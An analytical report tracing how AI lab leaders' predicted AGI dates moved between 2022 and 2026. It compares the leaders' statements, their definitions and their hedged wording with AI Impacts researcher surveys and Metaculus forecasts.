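# How AI Lab Leaders' Predicted Dates for AGI Moved Between 2022 and 2025

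## What counts as a predicted AGI date, and where the predictions are collected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. METR, a research group that tests AI models, quotes a 1997 definition under which AGI would be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that requires human intelligence. Between 2022 and 2025, the heads of the leading AI laboratories began telling interviewers that AGI was a few years away. This report examines whether their predicted dates moved earlier over that period and, if so, by how much.

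Five people matter most in this report. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, is its Chief AGI Scientist. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI.

Several OpenAI models serve as markers for the period. The company released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. In September 2024 it released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and in December 2024 it announced o3. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks o1 and o3 set off a wave of forecasts that AGI would arrive soon. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin 2026) describes the enthusiasm of early 2025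 and its collapse a few months later.

### Recording a prediction

A usable record of a prediction consists of the person's exact words, the date they said them, what they predicted and how strongly they claimed it.

The predicted date can depend on which of a speaker's sentences a source quotes. In April 2024 Musk spoke on X to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. BusinessLive (2024) quoted Musk as saying that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quoted a different sentence from the same conversation, in which Musk's "guess" was that such a system would come "probably around the end of next year". The first quotation gives a window running to April 2026, while the second gives the end of 2025. Morris's headline omits both "guess" and "probably".

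Predictions range in strength from "conceivable" and "could" through "probably" and a stated 50% up to "confident". *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reports that in May 2023 Hassabis thought human-level AI "could be" just a few years off. Almost no later event can contradict a "could", because it leaves room for decades. A 50% chance by 2028 is firmer. It is a median forecast, meaning that the speaker thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by that date. With "confident", it matters what the speaker is confident about. In January 2025 Time quoted a blog post in which Altman was "confident we know how to build AGI", which is a strong claim about know-how but doesn't give a date.

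### What each leader means by AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not exclude manual work, so it leaves open whether AGI needs robots. Altman has called AGI "a very sloppy term". Time also described a financial definition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, under which a system would reportedly count as AGI once it could earn the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, then $100 billion.

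Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets a higher bar. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated in January 2026 the definition he first published in 2024. The model must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It does not need a body, but it must have every interface that a person working remotely has, such as keyboard, video and internet access, and complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. Its makers must also be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

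In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Hassabis described AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans and "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board". A model that excels at mathematics but fails at something easy does not qualify. One of his tests is whether a system could have arrived at relativity with the information Einstein had. A year later, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he stressed the word "all" and added physical intelligence of the kind that athletes show. His estimate also lengthened, from 3–5 years to 5–10 years. This may be partly because he expected the same system to arrive later and partly because his definition had become more demanding, but the interviews don't show how much each contributed.

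Legg separates two thresholds that other speakers often treat as one. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg would say minimal AGI had been reached if a system passed a broad set of ordinary human tasks, and if teams of people with full access to its workings then searched for months without finding a weak point. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

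Two predictions that seem to disagree can turn out to be similar once they use the same definition of AGI. Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years is for something close to what Legg calls full AGI, while Legg's 2028 date is for an earlier milestone. Legg's full AGI would come three to six years after that, in 2031 to 2034, which falls within Hassabis's range of 2031 to 2036, counted from January 2026.

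Musk's threshold for AGI is AI "smarter than the smartest human", which does not specify which abilities count or whether the AI must outperform that person at all of them.

### Years remaining and the implied year

Leaders usually give a length of time, so readers have to work out the date. "Years remaining" is the time from the statement to AGI's predicted arrival, and the "implied year" is the date of the statement plus that time.

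If an executive said in June 2023 that AGI was three years away and said the same in June 2025, the predicted date would have slipped two years, from 2026 to 2028. A forecast like this, in which the number of years remaining stays the same as time passes, is a rolling horizon. "Shortening" here means that the predicted date moves earlier. In this example, that would require an answer of less than one year in June 2025, and even "two years away" would be a delay of one year.

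Speakers can lose track of their own predicted dates. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" and credited the estimate to his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. But that essay said powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", according to the passage reproduced by AI for Less Suffering, an online catalogue of claims about AI. One year from January 2026 is 2027, so the early end of his range had moved about a year later, although his wording suggested no change.

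Bare years and ranges also need a rule. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland treat a bare year as its midpoint, so "2030" becomes 2030.5. For a range, it is safest to keep both ends.

### What the compilations can show

Several people have collected such predictions. The most useful collection for measuring movement is *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch compiled in April 2026. Schwarz looked for people who had published at least two precise forecasts, with confidence intervals, under similar definitions of AGI. The shared definition is that machines can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than humans, though Schwarz concedes that for some of those included it is "a bit of a stretch".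 The chart covers thirteen people, FutureSearch itself and the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, with exceptions such as the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, the Metaculus community and Amodei all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster who updated, including Schwarz, moved to an earlier date.

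Some of their forecasts changed substantially. In the AI Futures Project's own records, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later, and Lifland's moved from 2032 in December 2024 to 2035 in January 2026. Both then moved about a year and a half earlier, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, though that companion piece tracks the "superhuman coder" as a stand-in for AGI. The two milestones differ slightly, since in April 2025 Lifland placed AGI a year after the superhuman coder.

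Wiblin's account of 2025 follows the same pattern, and his *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes the second reversal. This confirmation is only partly independent, because he too draws on Metaculus and on Kokotajlo and Lifland.

Little of this applies to the lab leaders, since only Amodei and Hassabis appear on the chart. Schwarz warns that "most conventionally famous people in AI don't make specific predictions" and that those who do seldom update them, so changes in their views can't be tracked. Even Amodei's position on the chart requires some interpretation, because a phrase like "could be as little as 1–2 years" does not specify a median. The chart also rounds all forecasts to four points in time, and some of the "late 2025" updates date from January 2026. This doesn't affect the broad pattern, but it makes the chart unreliable for determining whether someone's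 forecast changed before or after a particular model came out.

LessWrong, a discussion forum where the user jessicata gathers AI predictions every year, is a better source for the leaders' own words. The 2025 edition quotes all five leaders. Jessicata calls it a "convenience sample", weighted towards specific, near-term predictions that readers can check soon, and points out that people who make such predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. The collection therefore doesn't show what the typical expert thinks, but it does preserve changes in wording that a list of labels and years would hide. Amodei had written "could", but in 2025 Anthropic as a company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a much stronger claim about nearly the same date. Musk used "smarter than the smartest human" as a definition of AGI in 2024, but by 2025 he was applying almost the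 same test, "smarter than any human at anything", to what he now called digital superintelligence.

The years jessicata assigns to predictions are less reliable than the quotations. jessicata lists a range under its last year, so Amodei's "next 2-3 years" appears under 2028 and Hassabis's "3-5 years" under 2030. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's "five to twenty" years appears under 2045, although his range starts in 2030. A reader also asked why a prediction by the research group Forethought was dated 2035. Forethought had described a century of progress compressed into the ten years after transformative AI arrives, whenever that might be, but jessicata had counted the ten years from the date of the prediction. jessicata then replaced the entry.

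Keegan and Molla (2025), in *When is AGI coming?*, track predictions by the best-known names and "those who have the most to gain" for the business news site Sherwood News, and they set several definitions of AGI side by side. They acknowledge that "everyone hedges their bets". They also found that many of the women in AI whose views they looked up make no prediction, often because they do not think AGI will happen. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whom they quote, regard the term itself as a vague promise that serves the companies. People who reject the question give no date, so this list, like any collection of dates, leans towards people who believe AGI is coming. It is a fair guide to the claims circulating in mid-2025 but a weak guide to how predictions moved, because measuring movement takes at least two dated statements from the same person.

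80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups, including company leaders, and usefully lists each group's weaknesses. Leaders see the next generation of models first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but they also have money to raise, no particular training in forecasting and a record of excessive optimism. The numbers given for leaders are less reliable. The text puts their view at two to five years, while the summary table, dated January 2025 for this group, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, with the note "unclear definition". The leaders' statements that Wiblin quotes from that month contain no percentage. The 25% is therefore the reviewer's own conversion, perhaps a reasonable one, and quoting it as the leaders' prediction would be misleading.

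Secondhand accounts also distort predictions when they drop a hedge or merge two definitions. Glenn Lockwood writes in his online notes on AGI predictions that Amodei expects superintelligence "as early as 2026". Amodei had written about powerful AI, said it "could" come that early, and allowed that it might take much longer. In January 2025, Time wrote that Musk and Amodei both thought AI "could outsmart humans by 2026". That wording weakens Musk's "probably" to "could" and reduces Amodei's millions of tireless Nobel-level workers to AI that is smarter than people in some unspecified way.

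Comparing a mode with a median can misstate how far a forecast moved, even when both numbers are correct. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. That was their mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. When they published new forecasts some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The Guardian and others also mistook Lifland's settings in the group's online model for Kokotajlo's view. Under the midpoint rule for years given without a month, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028.5 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 mode instead gives a delay of three and a half years.

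## The leaders' statements in order, and how far each date moved

The earliest entries in the table below are Legg's forecast from about 2009 and a post by Musk from May 2022. For Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the table starts in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out. It therefore doesn't show whether either model changed their forecasts, and their full shift since 2022 could be larger or smaller than the figures here. Words in quotation marks are the speaker's own.

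| Date | Speaker and occasion | Wording | Thing predicted | Years remaining | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | Legg | 50% chance | AGI | 19 | 2028 |
| May 2022 | Musk, Twitter post | "I'd be surprised if we don't" | AGI | About 7 | By 2029 |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "could be" a few years | Human-level AI | "A few" | Unclear |
| May 2023 | Altman and two colleagues, OpenAI post | "conceivable" | AI above expert level in most domains | Up to 10 | By 2033 |
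| Aug 2023 | Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | Two to three years | AI that converses like an educated person | 2–3 | 2025–2026 |
| Apr 2024 | Musk, talk with Tangen | "probably around the end of next year" | AI smarter than any one human | Under 2 | End of 2025 |
| Sept 2024 | Altman, personal blog | "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence | About 5½–11 | 2030–2035 |
| Autumn 2024 | Hassabis | "as soon as 10 years" | AGI | 10 or more | 2034 or later |
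| Oct 2024 | Amodei, essay | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI | 1–2 or more | 2026 or later |
| Jan 2025 | Altman, Bloomberg interview | "probably" in Trump's term | AGI | Up to 4 | By Jan 2029 |
| Jan 2025 | Hassabis, Big Technology podcast | "probably a handful of years away" | AGI | 3–5 | 2028–2030 |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei, Davos | "next two or three years" | AI better than people at almost everything | 2–3 | 2027–2028 |
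| Jan 2025 | Amodei, Davos | "By 2026 or 2027" | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 1–3 | 2026–2027 |
| June 2025 | Musk, public talk | "next year for sure" | Digital superintelligence | Up to 1½ | By end of 2026 |
| Sept 2025 | Altman, Die Welt interview | "I'd be very surprised" if not | Models that do things people cannot | Up to 5 | By 2030 |
| 2025 | Legg | 50% chance | Minimal AGI | About 3 | 2028 |
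| Jan 2026 | Amodei, essay | "as little as 1–2 years away" | Powerful AI | 1–2 or more | 2027–2028 or later |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis, interview with Kantrowitz | Five to ten years | AGI | 5–10 | 2031–2036 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis, Stanford | Three to five years | AGI | 3–5 | 2029–2031 |
| Aug 2026 | Altman, Time interview | By December 2026 | AGI inside OpenAI | About ⅓ | End of 2026 |
| Oct 2026 | Hassabis, Wall Street Journal interview | Two to three years | AGI | 2–3 | 2028–2029 |

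### Musk

In a May 2022 reply to Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, Musk wrote that 2029 felt like a pivotal year and that he would "be surprised if we don't have AGI by then". The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes the post. Two critics of AI forecasts, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), had offered him that bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

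Musk kept his date of 2029 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and was still giving it in 2023, according to Cheddar. He changed it in the spring of 2024. He first claimed that AI would reach human level the following year and would probably outsmart all humans combined by 2029, as FOX 35 Orlando reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*. In April he told Tangen that his "guess" was the end of 2025. Fortune (2024) called this an "upgrade" on his earlier forecast of 2029, and the date had apparently moved up by about four years.

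Some of those four years may come from the phrasing. In the 2022 post, Musk gave a date by which he would be surprised not to have AGI, which is later than a best guess would be. In the 2024 interview he gave his best guess, and it was for AI smarter than any one human rather than for AGI. He could have held a best guess of 2026 or 2027 all along and still written the 2022 post.

Musk's June 2025 statement, in jessicata's collection, makes a better comparison with his 2022 post because both name a date by which he was close to certain. He thought digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and, if it didn't, then "next year for sure". That near-certain date had moved from 2029 to 2026, so three years is the safer figure for how much his timeline shortened. It may be an underestimate, since superintelligence sounds like a higher bar than AGI. Between April 2024 and June 2025 his best guess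 slipped a little, from the end of 2025 to some point in 2025 or 2026. Even that slip depends on which of his statements to Tangen is used, because the other one allowed until April 2026.

His date for AI that outsmarts all of humanity together hardly changed. In the spring of 2024 it was 2029. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that late that year he was "100%" sure of it by 2030. The later year is to be expected because he had gone from "probably" to complete certainty.

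### Altman

Altman has attached dates to several different achievements, which makes his record the hardest to reduce to one number.

The first statement comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman signed with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever on May 22, 2023. They thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations of the day. That is well beyond what the charter's definition of AGI requires. In February 2023 Altman had treated superintelligence as a matter for "the long term", as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) pointed out, but by May he wanted people to start planning for it. GPT-4 came out between the two statements. The February text gave no date, so we can't measure how far his prediction moved.

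In September 2024 he wrote on his blog that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)". He added in the same sentence that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there", as quoted in Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*. Two thousand days from that post is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and four thousand is September 2035. The middle date is within a few months of the ten-year limit in the 2023 post. His expectations for superintelligence had therefore not clearly moved in the sixteen months between the posts, although "a few thousand days" sounded urgent and headline writers treated it as news.

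His dates for AGI itself begin in January 2025, when he told Bloomberg it would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends on January 20, 2029. He told Trump the same thing shortly before the inauguration, according to a New York Times story cited in Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*.

That September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030, as Fortune (2025) reported. The later date probably reflects a difference in phrasing, as in Musk's case, rather than a one-year delay. He expected AGI "probably" by January 2029, which is consistent with being very surprised if it had not arrived by 2030.

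Altman's predicted dates came closer in 2026. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* reports his suggestion that by the end of 2028 data centers could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them. In July he described AGI as very close and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an account of a podcast interview on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A month later he gave Time his most specific prediction yet, for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) summarizes it, in the newsletter's words rather than Altman's, as an estimate that OpenAI will declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026. A company declaration about a system that outsiders may not have seen is an easier condition to meet than AGI that anyone can test.

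Measured from the end of Trump's term, Altman's predicted date moved about two years earlier between January 2025 and August 2026. But "during the term" covered any day from January 2025 to January 2029, and his new date is a month from the middle of that window, January 2027. He may have changed his mind, or he may only have become more precise about what he already believed. We can't tell which from the two statements.

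He has not given a new date since. On September 29 he announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). In early December he predicted that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*). On a podcast released on December 6, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. The singularity has no agreed threshold or set date (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

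### Hassabis

Hassabis made the largest single move of the five leaders, within a few months. In autumn 2024 he put AGI "as soon as 10 years" away, or 2034 at the earliest. In January 2025 he told the Big Technology podcast that it was "probably a handful of years away" and gave three to five years, or January 2028 to January 2030. Counting from October 2034, he had brought the date forward by about five to seven years. The true figure could be larger, because "as soon as" gives the earliest date he expected, and his central estimate must have been later.

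The starting point calls for some caution because it is a fragment of a sentence, and in May 2023 he already thought that human-level AI "could be" only a few years off. Without the autumn 2024 remark, his estimate would show almost no change between 2023 and January 2025.

By mid-2025, Hassabis's date for AGI was around 2030. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz it was five to ten years away, which put it between 2031 and 2036 and undid much of the earlier move, though he was also stressing a more demanding definition. His estimates then shortened again. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, reports that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he told an audience at Stanford's business school three to five years, give or take one, and in October he said two to three.

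The October figure comes from an interview with Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). "I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said. Three to five years from June 2026 runs from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and two to three years from October runs from October 2028 to October 2029. The near end moved eight months earlier and the far end twenty, so his estimate shortened by more than the time that had passed.

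Hassabis's October forecast has a midpoint of April 2029, only three months later than the midpoint of his January 2025 forecast, and a narrower range. In the twenty-one months between the two, his forecast had moved into the 2030s and back. Press reports that compare only "three to five" with "two to three" leave this out. Kanchwala is more careful in *'It's Soon'*, noting that other outlets cite longer windows from Davos and from a summit in India in February 2026, so "the exact trajectory is disputed". The interview with Kantrowitz suggests that the longer windows were quoted accurately.

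### Amodei

Amodei's forecast was still two to three years away in January 2025, as it had been in August 2023, so the implied date moved seventeen months later. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two to three years, which meant August 2025 to August 2026. In a Wall Street Journal interview at Davos in January 2025, quoted by Axios, he was "relatively confident" that models would gradually get better than people at almost everything over the "next two or three years", which meant January 2027 to January 2028.

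At Davos that same week, he also said there would be systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by "2026 or 2027", according to Gizmodo. Taking the midpoint of each year gives a range of July 2026 to July 2027. By that measure, the delay since his August 2023 prediction is eleven months, half a year shorter than under his other wording.

The comparison with 2023 is also somewhat unfair to him. He was describing to Patel a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. That is far below the Nobel-level system of his 2024 essay and below what he described at Davos. A more capable system should take longer to build, so at least part of the delay reflects a change in what he was predicting.

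From October 2024 on, Amodei changed both what he was predicting and its dates less than before. His January 2026 essay gave a range of January 2027 to January 2028, which starts about a year after the earliest date in his October 2024 essay. The new range is six months later than his "2026 or 2027" prediction, but no later than the "two or three years" he gave in January 2025, since both ranges end in January 2028. Schwarz's chart includes Amodei among those whose dates moved later during 2025, which is fair but depends on which of his statements is used as the baseline.

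Frontier Voices' *Predictions*, an anonymous collection of leaders' statements, reports that Amodei is 90% confident AI will match human-level cognition within ten years and has a "hunch" that it could take one or two. He is therefore less sure of the nearer date, which is the one that reaches headlines. The nearer date also gets repeated after it is out of date. Kanchwala's article of October 2026 passes on a report that cited his "two to three years" from Davos alongside Hassabis's new forecast, and a reader who missed the date of the remark would place Amodei's prediction almost two years too late.

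### Legg

Since 2009, Legg has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to Frontier Voices. He still gave that estimate in 2025, after the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the reasoning models. His date did not move, so the time remaining shrank from nineteen years to about three.

This makes him the best counterexample to the idea that every AI lab leader revised their views in these years. He works at the same company as Hassabis and presumably sees the same unreleased models, but he kept his date while Hassabis moved his by at least five years. He may have been less steady than he appears, because his 2025 forecast is for minimal AGI, the lower of his two thresholds. If in 2009 he had something closer to full AGI in mind, then he has kept the date by switching to an easier target, and his forecast for the original target has slipped to the early 2030s.

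### Which dates moved, and after which models

Musk and Hassabis both moved their dates earlier. Musk did so in spring 2024, a year after GPT-4 and several months before o1, having made no change in 2023. Hassabis did so between autumn 2024 and January 2025, as OpenAI released o1 and announced o3. Among the five leaders, only Hassabis made a large change that coincided with the reasoning models, and by January 2026 he had reversed much of it.

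Altman probably belongs with them, though the evidence is weaker. He gave his first date for AGI within weeks of o3, but he had no earlier date to compare it with. The two-year change came in 2026, and that figure depends on how one reads "during Trump's term".

Amodei's dates moved later, mostly by January 2025, while Legg's stayed the same. The reasoning models seem to have affected how firmly Amodei spoke more than which year he named. In October 2024 he said the AI he was predicting "could" come as early as 2026, and three months later he said "we will have" it by 2026 or 2027.

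Frontier Voices describes the heads of the leading laboratories as having "converged on a strikingly similar timeline". This was true of Amodei, Hassabis and Legg in late 2026, when their near dates all fell between 2027 and 2029. But Hassabis had moved his date earlier, from 2034, and Amodei had moved his later, from 2025, while Legg had predicted 2028 for seventeen years.

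## Comparing the leaders with AI researchers and Metaculus forecasters

Judging whether the leaders' dates are unusually early, and whether they moved unusually far, requires comparing them with what other informed people were forecasting at the time.

A fair comparison uses forecasts of the same event, with similar probabilities, made at about the same time. A leader's "could come as early as 2026" is best compared with the date by which another group gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving, because both describe an early possibility. A forecast from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, is a poor match for one from January 2025. Once the forecasts are matched as closely as possible, readers can compare how far apart the dates are and how far each has moved.

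### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The team writes individually to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and that 738 replied between June 12 and August 3, a response rate of 17%. In October 2023 the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers from six venues and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15% by its own count.

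Because response rates were low, the surveys may have overrepresented AI enthusiasts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team paid respondents and described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also checked who had not replied and found that researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely than others to respond. Those researchers also expected human-level AI sooner, so a more representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

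The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents consider feasibility, regardless of adoption, and assume that no major disruption halts science.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two versions of the question. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, respondents estimate in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the "fixed-years" version, they estimate how likely HLMI is within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent therefore gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

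AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which gives a smooth curve rising from zero towards 100%, and then averages the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability of HLMI by year t, the group's probability is F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n, with the two versions of the question weighted equally. The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. This date is often called the median forecast, though it need not match the middle respondent's answer or anyone else's. For example, if one of two respondents gave HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2047 and the other gave it 20%, the headline date would be 2047, even though neither gave a 50% chance for that year.

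*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the averaged curve reached 50% in 2060 in the 2022 survey and in 2047 in the 2023 survey. Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey, which is the figure AI Impacts first published before small changes to its code and data cleaning shifted it by a year.

Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers' predicted date moved only from 2061 to 2060. When AI Impacts first published the 2022 results, it described the timeline as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016, because the time remaining had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the predicted date was only two years earlier, or one year earlier on the corrected figures. In little more than a year after that, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved thirteen years earlier.

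The larger pool of venues does not seem to explain the jump, since Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion. Other forecasts in the survey moved less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027, so they had revised the middle of their forecast much more than their expectations for the next few years.

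The researchers' 10% date, 2027, is also a better comparison for Amodei's October 2024 essay than their 50% date, 2047. The essay said powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". That is about a year before the 10% date, even though HLMI covers physical work and Amodei's powerful AI does not. Most of the 21-year gap between 2026 and 2047 comes from comparing an early possibility with an even chance.

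No leader's date moved by thirteen years, as the researchers' did. Hassabis changed his the most, by five to seven years between autumn 2024 and January 2025. But the researchers started from a much later date, and Hassabis's change was proportionally larger. He cut the time remaining by at least half, while they cut it by about a third, after allowing for the months that had passed.

### How wording changes the researchers' answers

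The two versions of the HLMI question produced different dates in 2023. Respondents who named a year for each probability gave a 50% chance within 17 years, or about 2040. Those who named a probability for each period gave 34 years, or about 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate. Asking a chief executive when AGI will arrive is closer to the first version, so 2040 is arguably a fairer match for the leaders than the combined date of 2047. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37, which suggests that forecasts shortened under either wording.

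Another randomly selected group answered about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which AI Impacts defines as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for FAOL was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI, even though the two sound almost the same, because an occupation consists of tasks. The FAOL date had been 2164 in 2022, so it moved 48 years earlier, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier.

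Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap but can't say which is right. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or considered adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also mistakenly includes adoption, stating that FAOL requires economic deployment when the survey question asks only about feasibility.

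Researchers' answers about their own occupation also fit poorly with their HLMI answers. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours, while the HLMI answers imply about a 25% chance that AI will do every task by then, including AI research. The two figures combine answers in different ways, but that alone hardly explains such a large gap. The survey is therefore much better evidence for a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than for any particular year.

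*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats the HLMI and FAOL answers as two measurements of the same thing and combines them into one estimate, which is later than the HLMI date alone. Adamczewski also points out that people report the HLMI figure far more often. Quoting only the HLMI date of 2047 leaves out the FAOL answers, which make the researchers look much more cautious than the leaders.

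The way a paper summarizes its answers can also hide a change. Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 and 2023 surveys directly and found that the 50% date for FAOL had moved earlier, even though the published results seem to give the same year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median individual answer in 2016 for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years, which implies 2116. The 2023 results also give 2116, but that date comes from the averaged curves.

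Publication dates can also mislead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, but its journal version appeared in October 2025, two years after the researchers answered. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited it as a 2025 work and called it the most recent large survey of experts. The 2047 estimate comes from answers given eleven months before o1, but a reader could easily take it for what researchers thought after the reasoning models came out.

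The next survey, which 1,580 researchers answered, can show what they thought after o1. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates it to December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, but AI Impacts published the results only in 2026. The full title of AI Impacts' report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "sooner than we thought", but at least one forecast seems to have moved later. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. In the 2024 survey, Todd reports, the median was about 2054. Because this estimate doesn't measure when researchers expect HLMI, the figure to add to the series of 2061, 2060 and 2047 is the 2024 survey's 50% year for HLMI.

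### Metaculus

Metaculus combines the predictions of anyone who registers and lets them update at any time, so its forecasts can follow events much more closely than a yearly survey. Its main question on general AI asks when a single system will meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges, using text, images and audio, try to expose it as a machine.
- It can direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.
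- It scores at least 75% on every subject in a broad academic test, and 90% on average.
- It solves 90% of interview-level problems in a set of programming exercises at the first attempt.

A separate Metaculus question covers "weakly general" AI. It has four easier conditions, including a simpler Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game, and doesn't require a robot. Headlines use "the Metaculus AGI forecast" for either question, so a quoted date is of little use unless the reader knows which question it comes from.

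80,000 Hours thinks the main question is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so the model car condition could delay the date even if AI were already doing most office work. But none of the four conditions tests whether a system can pursue a long project or produce a new scientific idea, so a system could meet them all and still fall well short of what Amodei or Hassabis describes.

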